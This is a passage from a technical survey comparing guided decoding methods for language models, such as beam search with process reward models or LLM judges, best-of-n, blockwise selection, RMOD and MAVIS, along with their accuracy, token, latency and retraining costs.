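| 20 | 20 (best-of-n) | 57.8% | 56.7% | 54.2% |
| 20 | 10 | 61.4% | 59.9% | 52.7% |
| 20 | 5 | 62.9% | 57.1% | 49.5% |

The implicit scorer did slightly better than the standard process reward model when choosing among eight whole responses, but almost eight points worse when the search kept only two prefixes. A best-of-n test would not have shown this weakness. With the conditional scorer, discarding weak prefixes early improved results by up to five points with the same number of candidates.

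That gain did not appear reliably with another base model. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and a conditional scorer built on the same network, best-of-four reached 40.2%, while searches with four candidates reached 39.6% and 37.5%. With 20 candidates, the best search led best-of-n by only 1.5 points. On an unfamiliar set of Chinese examination problems, the conditional scorer's gains from search were again about four to five points with the smaller base model and small or negative with Llama.

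Even the better scorers often fail to choose a correct solution when one is available. In a separate best-of-n test on MATH500 with a different base model, at least one of 128 responses was correct for 90.2% of problems, but a 3-billion-parameter conditional scorer chose a correct one for only 56.6%. When Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained the scorer without the part that locates the first error, accuracy fell as n increased, from 47.0% at n = 8 to 38.2% at n = 128. This is over-optimisation measured against real answers, because the scorer had more correct responses to choose from but chose a correct one less often.

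Gan and colleagues also compared scorers on whole and partial solutions. Their scorer, described earlier, estimates whether each step breaks or repairs the argument. They kept four prefixes (W = 4) and sampled 4, 8 or 12 continuations of each. The base model had 1.7 billion parameters, and all the scorers except the last had 4 billion. The best-of-n column averages the results for n = 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128.

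| Scorer | Best-of-n | Search, K = 4 | Search, K = 8 | Search, K = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on step labels | 76.0% | 62.3% | 59.8% | 61.4% |
| Trained on final answers | 77.9% | 73.1% | 75.2% | 74.9% |
| Trained on both, without break and repair | 78.8% | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.6% |
| Trained on both, with break and repair | 78.3% | 76.0% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math process reward model, 7 billion | 79.9% | 74.8% | 74.0% | 75.8% |

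Gan and colleagues ran best-of-n and beam search as separate experiments without matching their budgets, so small differences between the columns mean little. Differences within each column are more informative. The five scorers were within four points of one another in best-of-n but spread over 18 points in beam search with K = 12. Only the break-and-repair scorer beat its best-of-n average in beam search, and only with at least eight continuations per prefix. The scorer trained on step labels did worse in beam search than a single unguided response, which was right 65.8% of the time.

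In their ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, beam search was again more sensitive than best-of-n to changes in how the scorer was trained. Without final-answer labels, the break-and-repair scorer lost 2.4 points in best-of-n and 12.5 in beam search. When they stopped the final-answer labels from training the earlier steps, it lost 0.5 points in best-of-n and 6.7 in beam search. Increasing the amount of final-answer data raised beam-search accuracy from about 69% to above 72% and left best-of-n nearly unchanged.

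The results also indicate that a search depends more on predicting success than on spotting mistakes. Gan and colleagues tested how well each scorer could find the first error in a solution, on a scale where 100 is perfect. The scorer trained on step labels got 56.6 and the one trained on final answers got 37.6, although the second guided beam search better. The large Qwen process reward model found errors best, with 70.5, but it guided the search less well than the break-and-repair scorer, which got 65.8 for finding errors.

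### Search guided by a language-model judge

Most requests have no answer key, so Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested prompted language models as scorers for open-ended questions. They used 200 medical and 200 scientific questions, each with a rubric listing points that a good answer should cover or avoid. Two judges, with 20 and 30 billion parameters, guided two base models with 1.5 and 8 billion. The answers can't be checked the way a number can, so a separate model with 120 billion parameters graded them against the rubrics.

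Best-of-n improved on a single response in all 32 combinations of base model, judge, subject and n. The average gain rose from 7.8 points at n = 4 to 17.2 at n = 40. In the beam search, each judge scored every partial response from 0 to 100 for its potential to become a good answer. The search sampled four continuations of each prefix and kept one, two or five prefixes. The table gives scores out of 100.

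| Base model and subject | Judge | One unguided response | W = 1 | W = 2 | W = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, science | 20 billion | 36.5 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 46.3 |
| 1.5 billion, science | 30 billion | 36.5 | 41.5 | 44.7 | 48.9 |
| 1.5 billion, medicine | 20 billion | 26.4 | 30.7 | 36.4 | 44.9 |
| 1.5 billion, medicine | 30 billion | 26.4 | 38.1 | 46.4 | 52.3 |
| 8 billion, science | 20 billion | 55.1 | 40.5 | 45.4 | 51.0 |
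| 8 billion, science | 30 billion | 55.1 | 45.7 | 49.1 | 54.8 |
| 8 billion, medicine | 20 billion | 52.2 | 46.4 | 55.6 | 60.4 |
| 8 billion, medicine | 30 billion | 52.2 | 53.0 | 61.9 | 66.0 |

Search did worse than a single unguided response in seven of the 24 cases, all with the larger base model and six of them in science. With four candidates per step, search lost an average of 0.9 points across the eight rows, whereas best-of-four gained 7.8 while generating a similar amount of text. The searches with more prefixes did better in every row. Each prefix still had four continuations, so the improvement must come from keeping more prefixes during the search and having more finished responses to choose from at the end.

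The judges could read the grader's rubric, which they would not have in ordinary use. With this access, best-of-n consistently improved results, but beam search still failed in some cases. A judge with a rubric for the finished answer still has to predict whether an unfinished one will meet it. For example, an opening that immediately covers three points of the rubric may score higher than one that defines its terms first and covers six points later.

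The same study tried a simpler use of a judge. One round of written feedback, followed by one revision, improved the average score in all eight combinations of base model, judge and subject, by 1.1 to 22.8 points.

### Agents and recommendation systems

KARL, a knowledge agent from 2026, extends step-level guidance to actions by using a small value model to guide the agent at each one. Actions also give a search natural places to stop and choose, whereas long reasoning has no obvious steps. A single response can contain hundreds of line breaks, often in the middle of a thought. This is partly why Wang and colleagues cut reasoning into blocks of fixed length.

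PROMISE and Reward Guided Decoding, two systems from the same year, apply guidance to recommendations. Recommendations have no correct answers to check against, so the closest substitute is a live trial that randomly assigns users to guided or unguided recommendations and compares their behavior. If the guidance serves several business objectives, such as viewing time and purchases, the trial has to measure each one separately.

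### When beam search beats best-of-n

These studies disagree in large part because their scorers differ in how accurately they score unfinished text. Beam search depends on this accuracy far more than best-of-n, which scores only finished text. The scorers that made search worthwhile were trained on partial solutions or on solutions with labelled steps, and most were also trained on the final outcomes of those solutions.

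The standard reward model in Wang and colleagues' study looks like an exception, because it learned to score whole responses and still improved the search by 1.7 points. The block length may explain this, since a prefix of 4,096 tokens or more usually contains a good part of the solution. Some errors are hard to detect even at that length. In one example from the study, a block with a serious algebraic mistake still got a value of 0.337 because the reasoning around the mistake was coherent.

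Difficulty matters because even a fairly inaccurate scorer can help on a hard problem and do harm on an easy one. The table gives the chance that all eight parts of the earlier response are right, assuming the scorer chooses wrongly 20% of the time whenever it has both right and wrong candidates to choose from.

| Procedure | Base model gets each part right 50% of the time | Base model gets each part right 95% of the time |
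|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, n = 4 | 1.2% | 83% |
| Blockwise selection, K = 4 | 11% | 74% |

On the hard problem, best-of-n almost never has a correct response among its four whole responses. On the easy problem, it nearly always does, and it risks a scoring mistake only once, whereas blockwise selection risks one at every part. This would produce the pattern that Snell and colleagues found, in which beam search did better on harder problems. It may also help explain why judge-guided search improved the weaker base model everywhere and harmed the stronger one on science questions, although those experiments did not vary difficulty separately from the model.

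Losing diversity makes it harder to recover from wrong choices, so keeping many prefixes helps. Wang and colleagues got the best results with only two continuations per prefix at all five budgets they tested. This search discards half of its candidates at each step, so it keeps 128 prefixes at a budget of 256. Earlier studies found that four continuations worked best, so the right number probably depends on the scorer and the task.

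Retraining the base model can also reduce diversity. Wang and colleagues trained their smallest base model further with reinforcement learning. The retrained model did well with few samples, but with 32 samples per problem, the original model found at least one right answer more often on two of the four competitions. With the retrained model, guided search was still more accurate than both kinds of vote on whole responses.

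The effect of a larger budget depends on the other three conditions. More independent samples make it more likely that at least one is right, which reduces the advantage of searching for a good response. This happened in the school-mathematics experiment by Yu and colleagues. A larger budget also allows more over-optimisation. In the experiments by Zhang, Shan and colleagues with the 3-billion-parameter base model, increasing the candidates per step from 20 to 100 raised the conditional scorer's best result on MATH500 from 62.9% to 64.1% but lowered the implicit scorer's from 54.2% to 52.6%.

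Beam search is therefore most likely to be more accurate than best-of-n when the problems are hard for the base model, the budget is modest, and the scorer was trained on partial solutions similar to those it will rank. At larger budgets, beam search needs many prefixes and a final vote to stay more accurate. Before building a search, a developer can test the scorer with little compute by having the base model finish partial responses several times, as Park and colleagues did, and checking whether the scorer gives higher ranks to prefixes that lead to a right answer more often.

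## What guidance costs in tokens, scorer calls and delay

Comparisons between methods usually hold the number of candidates or generated tokens equal. Neither count includes the scorers' computation or the time the user waits, and a method can be efficient by one measure and inefficient by another.

### Counting tokens, calls and rounds

Suppose a response has L = 256 tokens, blocks have B = 16 tokens, the software samples 16 candidates (K = n = 16), and two separate models score them (M = 2). A call is one scorer scoring one candidate. Many calls can run in parallel, so the number of scoring rounds also matters. A scoring round is a point where the software must wait for scores before continuing.

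For best-of-16, the base model generates 16 × 256 = 4,096 tokens. Each of the two scorers processes every response once, for a total of 32 calls and 8,192 tokens. Blockwise selection also generates 4,096 tokens, in 16 steps, each with 16 candidates of 16 tokens. But each scorer scores all 16 candidates at every step, so the total rises to 512 calls.

The number of response tokens the scorer processes in those 512 calls depends on caching. A scorer that processes text from left to right computes intermediate results for each token that later tokens do not change. If the software stores these results, the scorer processes only the 16 new tokens of each candidate, again 8,192 in total. Otherwise, it also reprocesses the whole prefix for every candidate, for a total of 69,632. Reprocessing multiplies the number of response tokens processed by (L/B + 1)/2, which is 8.5 here and 32.5 for a response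 of 1,024 tokens.

| Procedure | Tokens generated | Scorer calls | Response tokens read, cached | Response tokens read, uncached | Scoring rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 256 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best-of-16 | 4,096 | 32 | 8,192 | 8,192 | 1 |
| Blockwise selection, K = 16 | 4,096 | 512 | 8,192 | 69,632 | 16 |
| Token reweighting, 20 candidates | 256 | 10,240 | 10,240 | 1,315,840 | 256 |

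Guided beam search with four prefixes and four continuations of each requires the same amount of generation and scoring as blockwise selection with 16 candidates. In token reweighting, extra candidates require no extra generation because the base model already has a probability for every next token, but each scorer has to score all 20 candidates at every position. Scoring 40, as Carleton and colleagues did, would double the calls to 20,480.

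These counts exclude the prompt. In blockwise selection, a 500-token prompt adds 1,000 tokens for the scorers to process if both cache it, and 256,000 if they reprocess it on every call.

Token counts also leave out model size, although running a model on one token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter. With a 7-billion-parameter base model and two 1-billion-parameter scorers, best-of-16 and cached blockwise selection each take about 74 trillion operations. Without caching, blockwise selection takes about 197 trillion, most of them in the small scorers. Cached token reweighting takes about 24 trillion.

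Xie and colleagues put the extra computation for scoring the k most probable tokens at nearly k-fold. That is about right for one scorer as large as the base model, but with the two small scorers in this example, scoring 20 candidates multiplies the computation by only 6.7.

Scorers also take up memory. At two bytes per parameter, the base model needs 14 gigabytes and each small scorer adds 2, while two scorers of the base model's size would add 28. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 also stores about half a megabyte of intermediate results per token, so 16 complete candidate responses take up about 2.1 gigabytes. In blockwise selection, all candidates share a prefix, so the last step needs only about 0.26 gigabytes if the software stores that prefix once.

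### Measured delay

Son and colleagues timed their worst-case method, RMOD, and competing methods on the Helpful-Harmless prompts, using one A100 GPU with K = 16 and B = 16. Their scorer was a single GPT-2 large network with two outputs, so a full-length response took 256 scorer calls instead of 512. The last column scales their figures to 256 tokens.

| Method | Seconds per 100 tokens | Seconds per 256 tokens |
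|---|---|---|
| RMOD | 3.28 | 8.4 |
| Blockwise selection, equal weights | 3.14 | 8.0 |
| Best-of-16 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Base model alone | 0.32 | 0.8 |

RMOD's search for worst-case weights adds 0.14 seconds per 100 tokens, or about 4.5%. In a second test, on 100 UltraFeedback prompts, RMOD's running time did not differ statistically significantly from that of equal weights. A more elaborate rule for combining scores therefore adds little time compared with blockwise selection itself.

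Best-of-16 generates 16 times as much text as the base model alone but takes only about three times as long on an otherwise idle graphics processor. The processor can generate the 16 texts in parallel, and a single text leaves much of its capacity unused. On a busy server, other users' requests would fill that capacity, so best-of-16 would cost the operator closer to 16 times as much as a single response.

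Blockwise selection with equal weights takes about three times as long as best-of-16, although both generate the same number of tokens. The extra 0.34 seconds per block covers both scoring the candidates and restarting the base model from the chosen prefix. The measurements do not separate the two, so they do not show how much time better caching would save.

A person reading the response as it appears may still prefer blockwise selection. At RMOD's speed, the first block is ready after about half a second, whereas best-of-16 shows nothing for 2.6 seconds. RMOD then produces about 30 tokens per second, several times faster than most people read. Guided beam search loses this advantage because the software can only show text that all the surviving prefixes share. The total delay matters more when another program needs the complete response.

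### Equal candidates, equal tokens or equal delay

Son and colleagues also compared RMOD's rewards for 16-token blocks and for whole 256-token responses. Using whole responses is best-of-n with weights set by RMOD's method.

| Candidates | Tokens generated | Worst-case reward, blocks | KL bound, blocks (nats) | Worst-case reward, whole responses | KL bound, whole responses (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
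| 2 | 512 | 0.68 | 2.9 | 0.46 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1,024 | 0.95 | 9.4 | 0.62 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 2,048 | 1.13 | 18.1 | 0.74 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 4,096 | 1.27 | 27.7 | 0.80 | 3.0 |

Blockwise selection has the higher reward at every K. With four candidates, it also beats best-of-16 while generating a quarter as many tokens. Son and colleagues conclude that it performs better and uses compute more efficiently, since the scorer can be much smaller than the base model and runs only once per block.

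For these two methods, equal K also means equal generated tokens. In token reweighting, a larger K adds scorer calls but no generated tokens, so at equal K it generates far fewer tokens than the other two. With the same token budget as best-of-16, token reweighting could generate 16 complete guided responses and return the best one.

Comparing the methods at equal delay is harder because the timings cover only K = 16. With four candidates, RMOD would use a quarter of the token budget. If the extra time per block shrank in proportion to K, it would take about 1.0 second per 100 tokens, the same as best-of-16. If the extra time were fixed, RMOD would take about 2.7 seconds.

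Another comparison gives best-of-n the full 3.28 seconds that RMOD takes. The timings for one and 16 responses suggest that each extra response adds about 0.045 seconds per 100 tokens, so about 66 responses would fit into that time. Doubling n from 8 to 16 raised the reward by only 0.06, and two more doublings at that rate, to 64 responses, would bring it to about 0.93. Blockwise selection would probably still earn a higher reward at equal delay, at least for a small base model on an idle processor.

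At equal KL divergence, the order is reversed. Blockwise selection with two candidates and best-of-16 both have an upper bound of about 3 nats on their divergence, but blockwise selection gets a reward of 0.68 and best-of-16 gets 0.80. Best-of-16 uses eight times as many tokens. The true divergences may differ by more than the bounds do.

The advantage in reward also nearly disappears when GPT-4o is the judge. Best-of-16 with equal weights, scored directly by the reward models, had a win rate of 57.0% against the base model, while blockwise selection with equal weights had 57.6%. The difference is about six prompts out of 1,024, well within sampling error, and blockwise selection has three times the delay. RMOD reached 59.1%, but its two-point lead over best-of-16 could also be due to chance.

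### Cheaper scoring

The simplest way to reduce computation is to use a smaller scorer. Quamar and colleagues guided base models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters with a 0.3-billion-parameter scorer for helpfulness and harmlessness, and a 0.07-billion-parameter scorer for film-review sentiment. For mathematics, they used a 7-billion-parameter scorer. In the 256-token example with one scorer and no caching, the 0.3-billion-parameter scorer would add about 36% to the arithmetic of a 7-billion-parameter base model, while the mathematics scorer would add 850%.

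The two smaller scorers, DeBERTa and DistilBERT, process text in both directions, so their results for early tokens change when new text arrives. The software has to process the whole prefix again instead of reusing those results. This matters little for a very small scorer, but a large one should process text from left to right.

Small models can have other limits. Son and colleagues excluded UltraFeedback prompts longer than 200 tokens to stay within their GPT-2 scorer's length limit. In MAVIS, the value models must use the base model's tokenizer, which narrows the choice of scorers.

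Token reweighting makes so many scorer calls that how the software groups them also affects speed. Carleton and colleagues append all the candidate tokens to one copy of the prefix and block them from influencing one another, so the value model can score 40 candidates in one pass instead of 40. This sped up generation when the software produced several responses at once, but not when it produced only one.

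Replacing the two scorers in the example with one network that has two outputs cuts blockwise selection from 512 scorer calls to 256 and halves the tokens read. The three-output value model that Carleton and colleagues trained for MAVIS beat rewarded soups on the weighted sum of rewards at five of six weightings and scored 0.81 against 0.84 at the sixth. The test did not compare it with the separate value models, so it does not show how much performance was lost by combining them.

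Xie and colleagues get a similar saving in memory and running time by merging the value models' parameters. However, a merged scorer works for only one set of objective weights. If 20 users each want a different balance of helpfulness and harmlessness, the software needs 20 merged scorers and can't score all the requests in one batch. Carleton and colleagues point out the same problem for rewarded soups. A network with one output per objective avoids this problem because the software applies each user's weights after scoring.

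Longer blocks also reduce the scoring work. With B = 64, the example needs 128 calls and four scoring rounds, and without caching the scorers read 20,480 tokens instead of 69,632. On the Helpful-Harmless prompts, though, RMOD's win rates fell as blocks grew longer than 16 tokens.

### Uneven budgets and early rejection

Another approach is to use the same number of tokens more effectively. AdaBeam, the beam-search version of Adaptive Blockwise Search by Quamar and colleagues, changes the number of prefixes it keeps from block to block. If it keeps k₁ prefixes after the first block and k₂ after the second, the second step generates k₁ × k₂ blocks. Widths of 4, 4, 4 and 4 therefore require 4 + 16 + 16 + 16 = 52 blocks. Widths of 8, 4, 2 and 1 require 8 + 32 + 8 + 2 = 50 blocks and consider twice as many first blocks.

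On the Helpful-Harmless prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, schedules that started wide and narrowed had the highest win rates against the base model:

| Base model | Narrowing | Constant | Widening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 82.2% | 78.5% | 75.3% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 81.6% | 76.1% | 73.9% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 78.6% | 76.9% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, fine-tuned | 86.4% | 83.2% | 77.7% |

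The narrowing schedule beat the constant one by an average of 3.5 points. If each win rate comes from 300 prompts, as in the study's main experiments, its standard error is about two points, so no single row is convincing. But the narrowing schedule scored higher in all four rows, so the gain is probably real, though modest.

Quamar and colleagues attribute the gain to how much candidates differ. On 50 prompts, the variance of the scores fell nearly 46% from the first block to the second, and over 75% by the fourth. Choosing among candidates with similar scores gains little. This supports giving more candidates to the first block, but perhaps not as many as some of their schedules do.

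As a rough calculation, suppose scores are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1, 0.73, 0.6 and 0.5 in the four blocks (the third is a guess between its neighbours). If the expected gains add up, selecting from three candidates per block gains 2.39 points. A schedule of 4, 3, 3 and 2 candidates gains 2.44, but 6, 3, 2 and 1 gains 2.22, because the last block has only one candidate to choose from. In the experiments, however, steep schedules did best, with each block getting 40 to 60% as many candidates as the one before. Either the first block affects the result in ways this calculation omits, or 50 prompts were too few to find the best schedule.

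Early rejection generates fewer tokens by abandoning weak responses before they are complete. Quamar and colleagues place both *TreeBoN* and *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024) in this group. Suppose the software starts 16 responses, each 256 tokens long if completed, and discards the worse half after 64, 128 and 192 tokens. The base model then generates 16 × 64 + 8 × 64 + 4 × 64 + 2 × 64 = 1,920 tokens, less than half of the 4,096 that best-of-16 needs. With two scorers, the three rounds of discarding and the final choice between the two remaining responses take 60 calls.

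Early rejection still returns one of 16 independent responses, so the best-of-16 bound on KL divergence applies. However, it can't improve a response by branching from a good opening. TreeBoN does this by generating new continuations from the surviving prefixes. If it returns to 16 candidates after each cut, it generates the full 4,096 tokens and takes as much computation as a guided beam search with 64-token blocks.

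Early rejection helps only if the early scores are informative. If the three cuts in the example were no better than chance, the software would in effect choose the better of two random responses. Best-of-7 would choose from seven responses and use fewer tokens (1,792). Making the first cut later is safer but saves fewer tokens. Keeping all 16 responses until the halfway point and then only the best four takes 2,560 tokens.

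Even when early rejection works, it may not make a single request much faster, because the surviving response still needs 256 sequential steps and an idle processor can run the other responses alongside it with little delay. Early rejection helps most on a busy server, where each abandoned response frees capacity for another user.

### Distilling guided responses into the model

Fine-tuning the base model on guided responses removes the extra computation and delay of guidance from later requests. Son and colleagues trained a distilled version of RMOD this way, with three passes through 16,000 guided responses. It generates 100 tokens in 0.32 seconds, the same as the original base model. Its worst-case reward is 1.00, which is between the values for RMOD with four candidates and with eight.

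Generating the training data accounts for a large part of the compute needed for distillation. Son and colleagues report that running a method on 1,000 prompts took about two hours on one A100, so 16,000 would take roughly 32 hours. Each response from the distilled model then takes about 7.6 seconds less than one from RMOD. Recovering the time spent generating the data therefore takes about 15,000 responses, plus about 470 for each hour of fine-tuning. A moderately busy service could reach that number within a day.

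Distillation suits RMOD particularly well because users never chose its weights. With MAVIS, a model distilled at one setting would take that choice away.

### When retraining becomes cheaper

Training the value models may take as much compute as retraining the base model. Carleton and colleagues needed about 19.3 GPU-hours to collect responses and train value models for summary quality and faithfulness with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Retraining the base model with PPO for both objectives took just under 17 hours.

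The amount of training data varied by objective. The two summary objectives used at most about 10,400 trees of responses, with each response no longer than 48 tokens. Helpfulness alone, with the same base model, used 24,000 trees with responses of up to 128 tokens, and two-thirds of those trees came from the slower guided system. Some of the work can be reused, because different reward models can score the same base-model responses. Several machines can also collect responses at the same time. Training a value model takes less memory than training the base model.

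A developer who wants one fixed balance of objectives has little reason to use guidance to save money. Retraining for that balance would take about 8.5 hours, half of the PPO total, compared with 19.3 hours for the value models, and the retrained model is also cheaper to run.

The calculation changes when users need many weightings. With two objectives and weights in steps of 0.1, there are 11 weightings, and retraining for each would take about 94 hours. Guidance saves about 74 of those hours but uses more time on every response. If the extra time is 7.2 seconds, as for 256 tokens of equal-weight blockwise selection in the RMOD timings, the saving lasts for about 37,000 responses:

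(94 − 19.3) hours × 3,600 / 7.2 seconds ≈ 37,000

The delays from guidance would add up to the time needed for retraining after about five weeks at 1,000 requests a day, or within an hour at a million a day. This estimate is rough because it combines training times for a 13-billion-parameter model with delays for a 2-billion-parameter one. With a larger base model, guidance would probably add more time per response, so the break-even point would come sooner.

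With weights set in steps of 0.1, adding a third objective raises the number of possible weightings from 11 to 66. Retraining for each one would take about 560 hours in total, while training three value models would take about 29 at the same rate. Guidance would therefore take fewer total hours than retraining for about the first 270,000 responses. It suits services with many objectives, varied users and modest traffic.

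Rewarded soups avoids retraining for every weighting. It needs only one retrained model per objective, so 17 hours of training covers every balance between the two summary objectives. It also runs a single model at the base model's speed. On compute and speed, it beats guidance at any volume of use, except when a server processes requests with different weights in the same batch. The argument for guidance over rewarded soups therefore depends on response quality, and the judge in the MAVIS tests did favour guidance.
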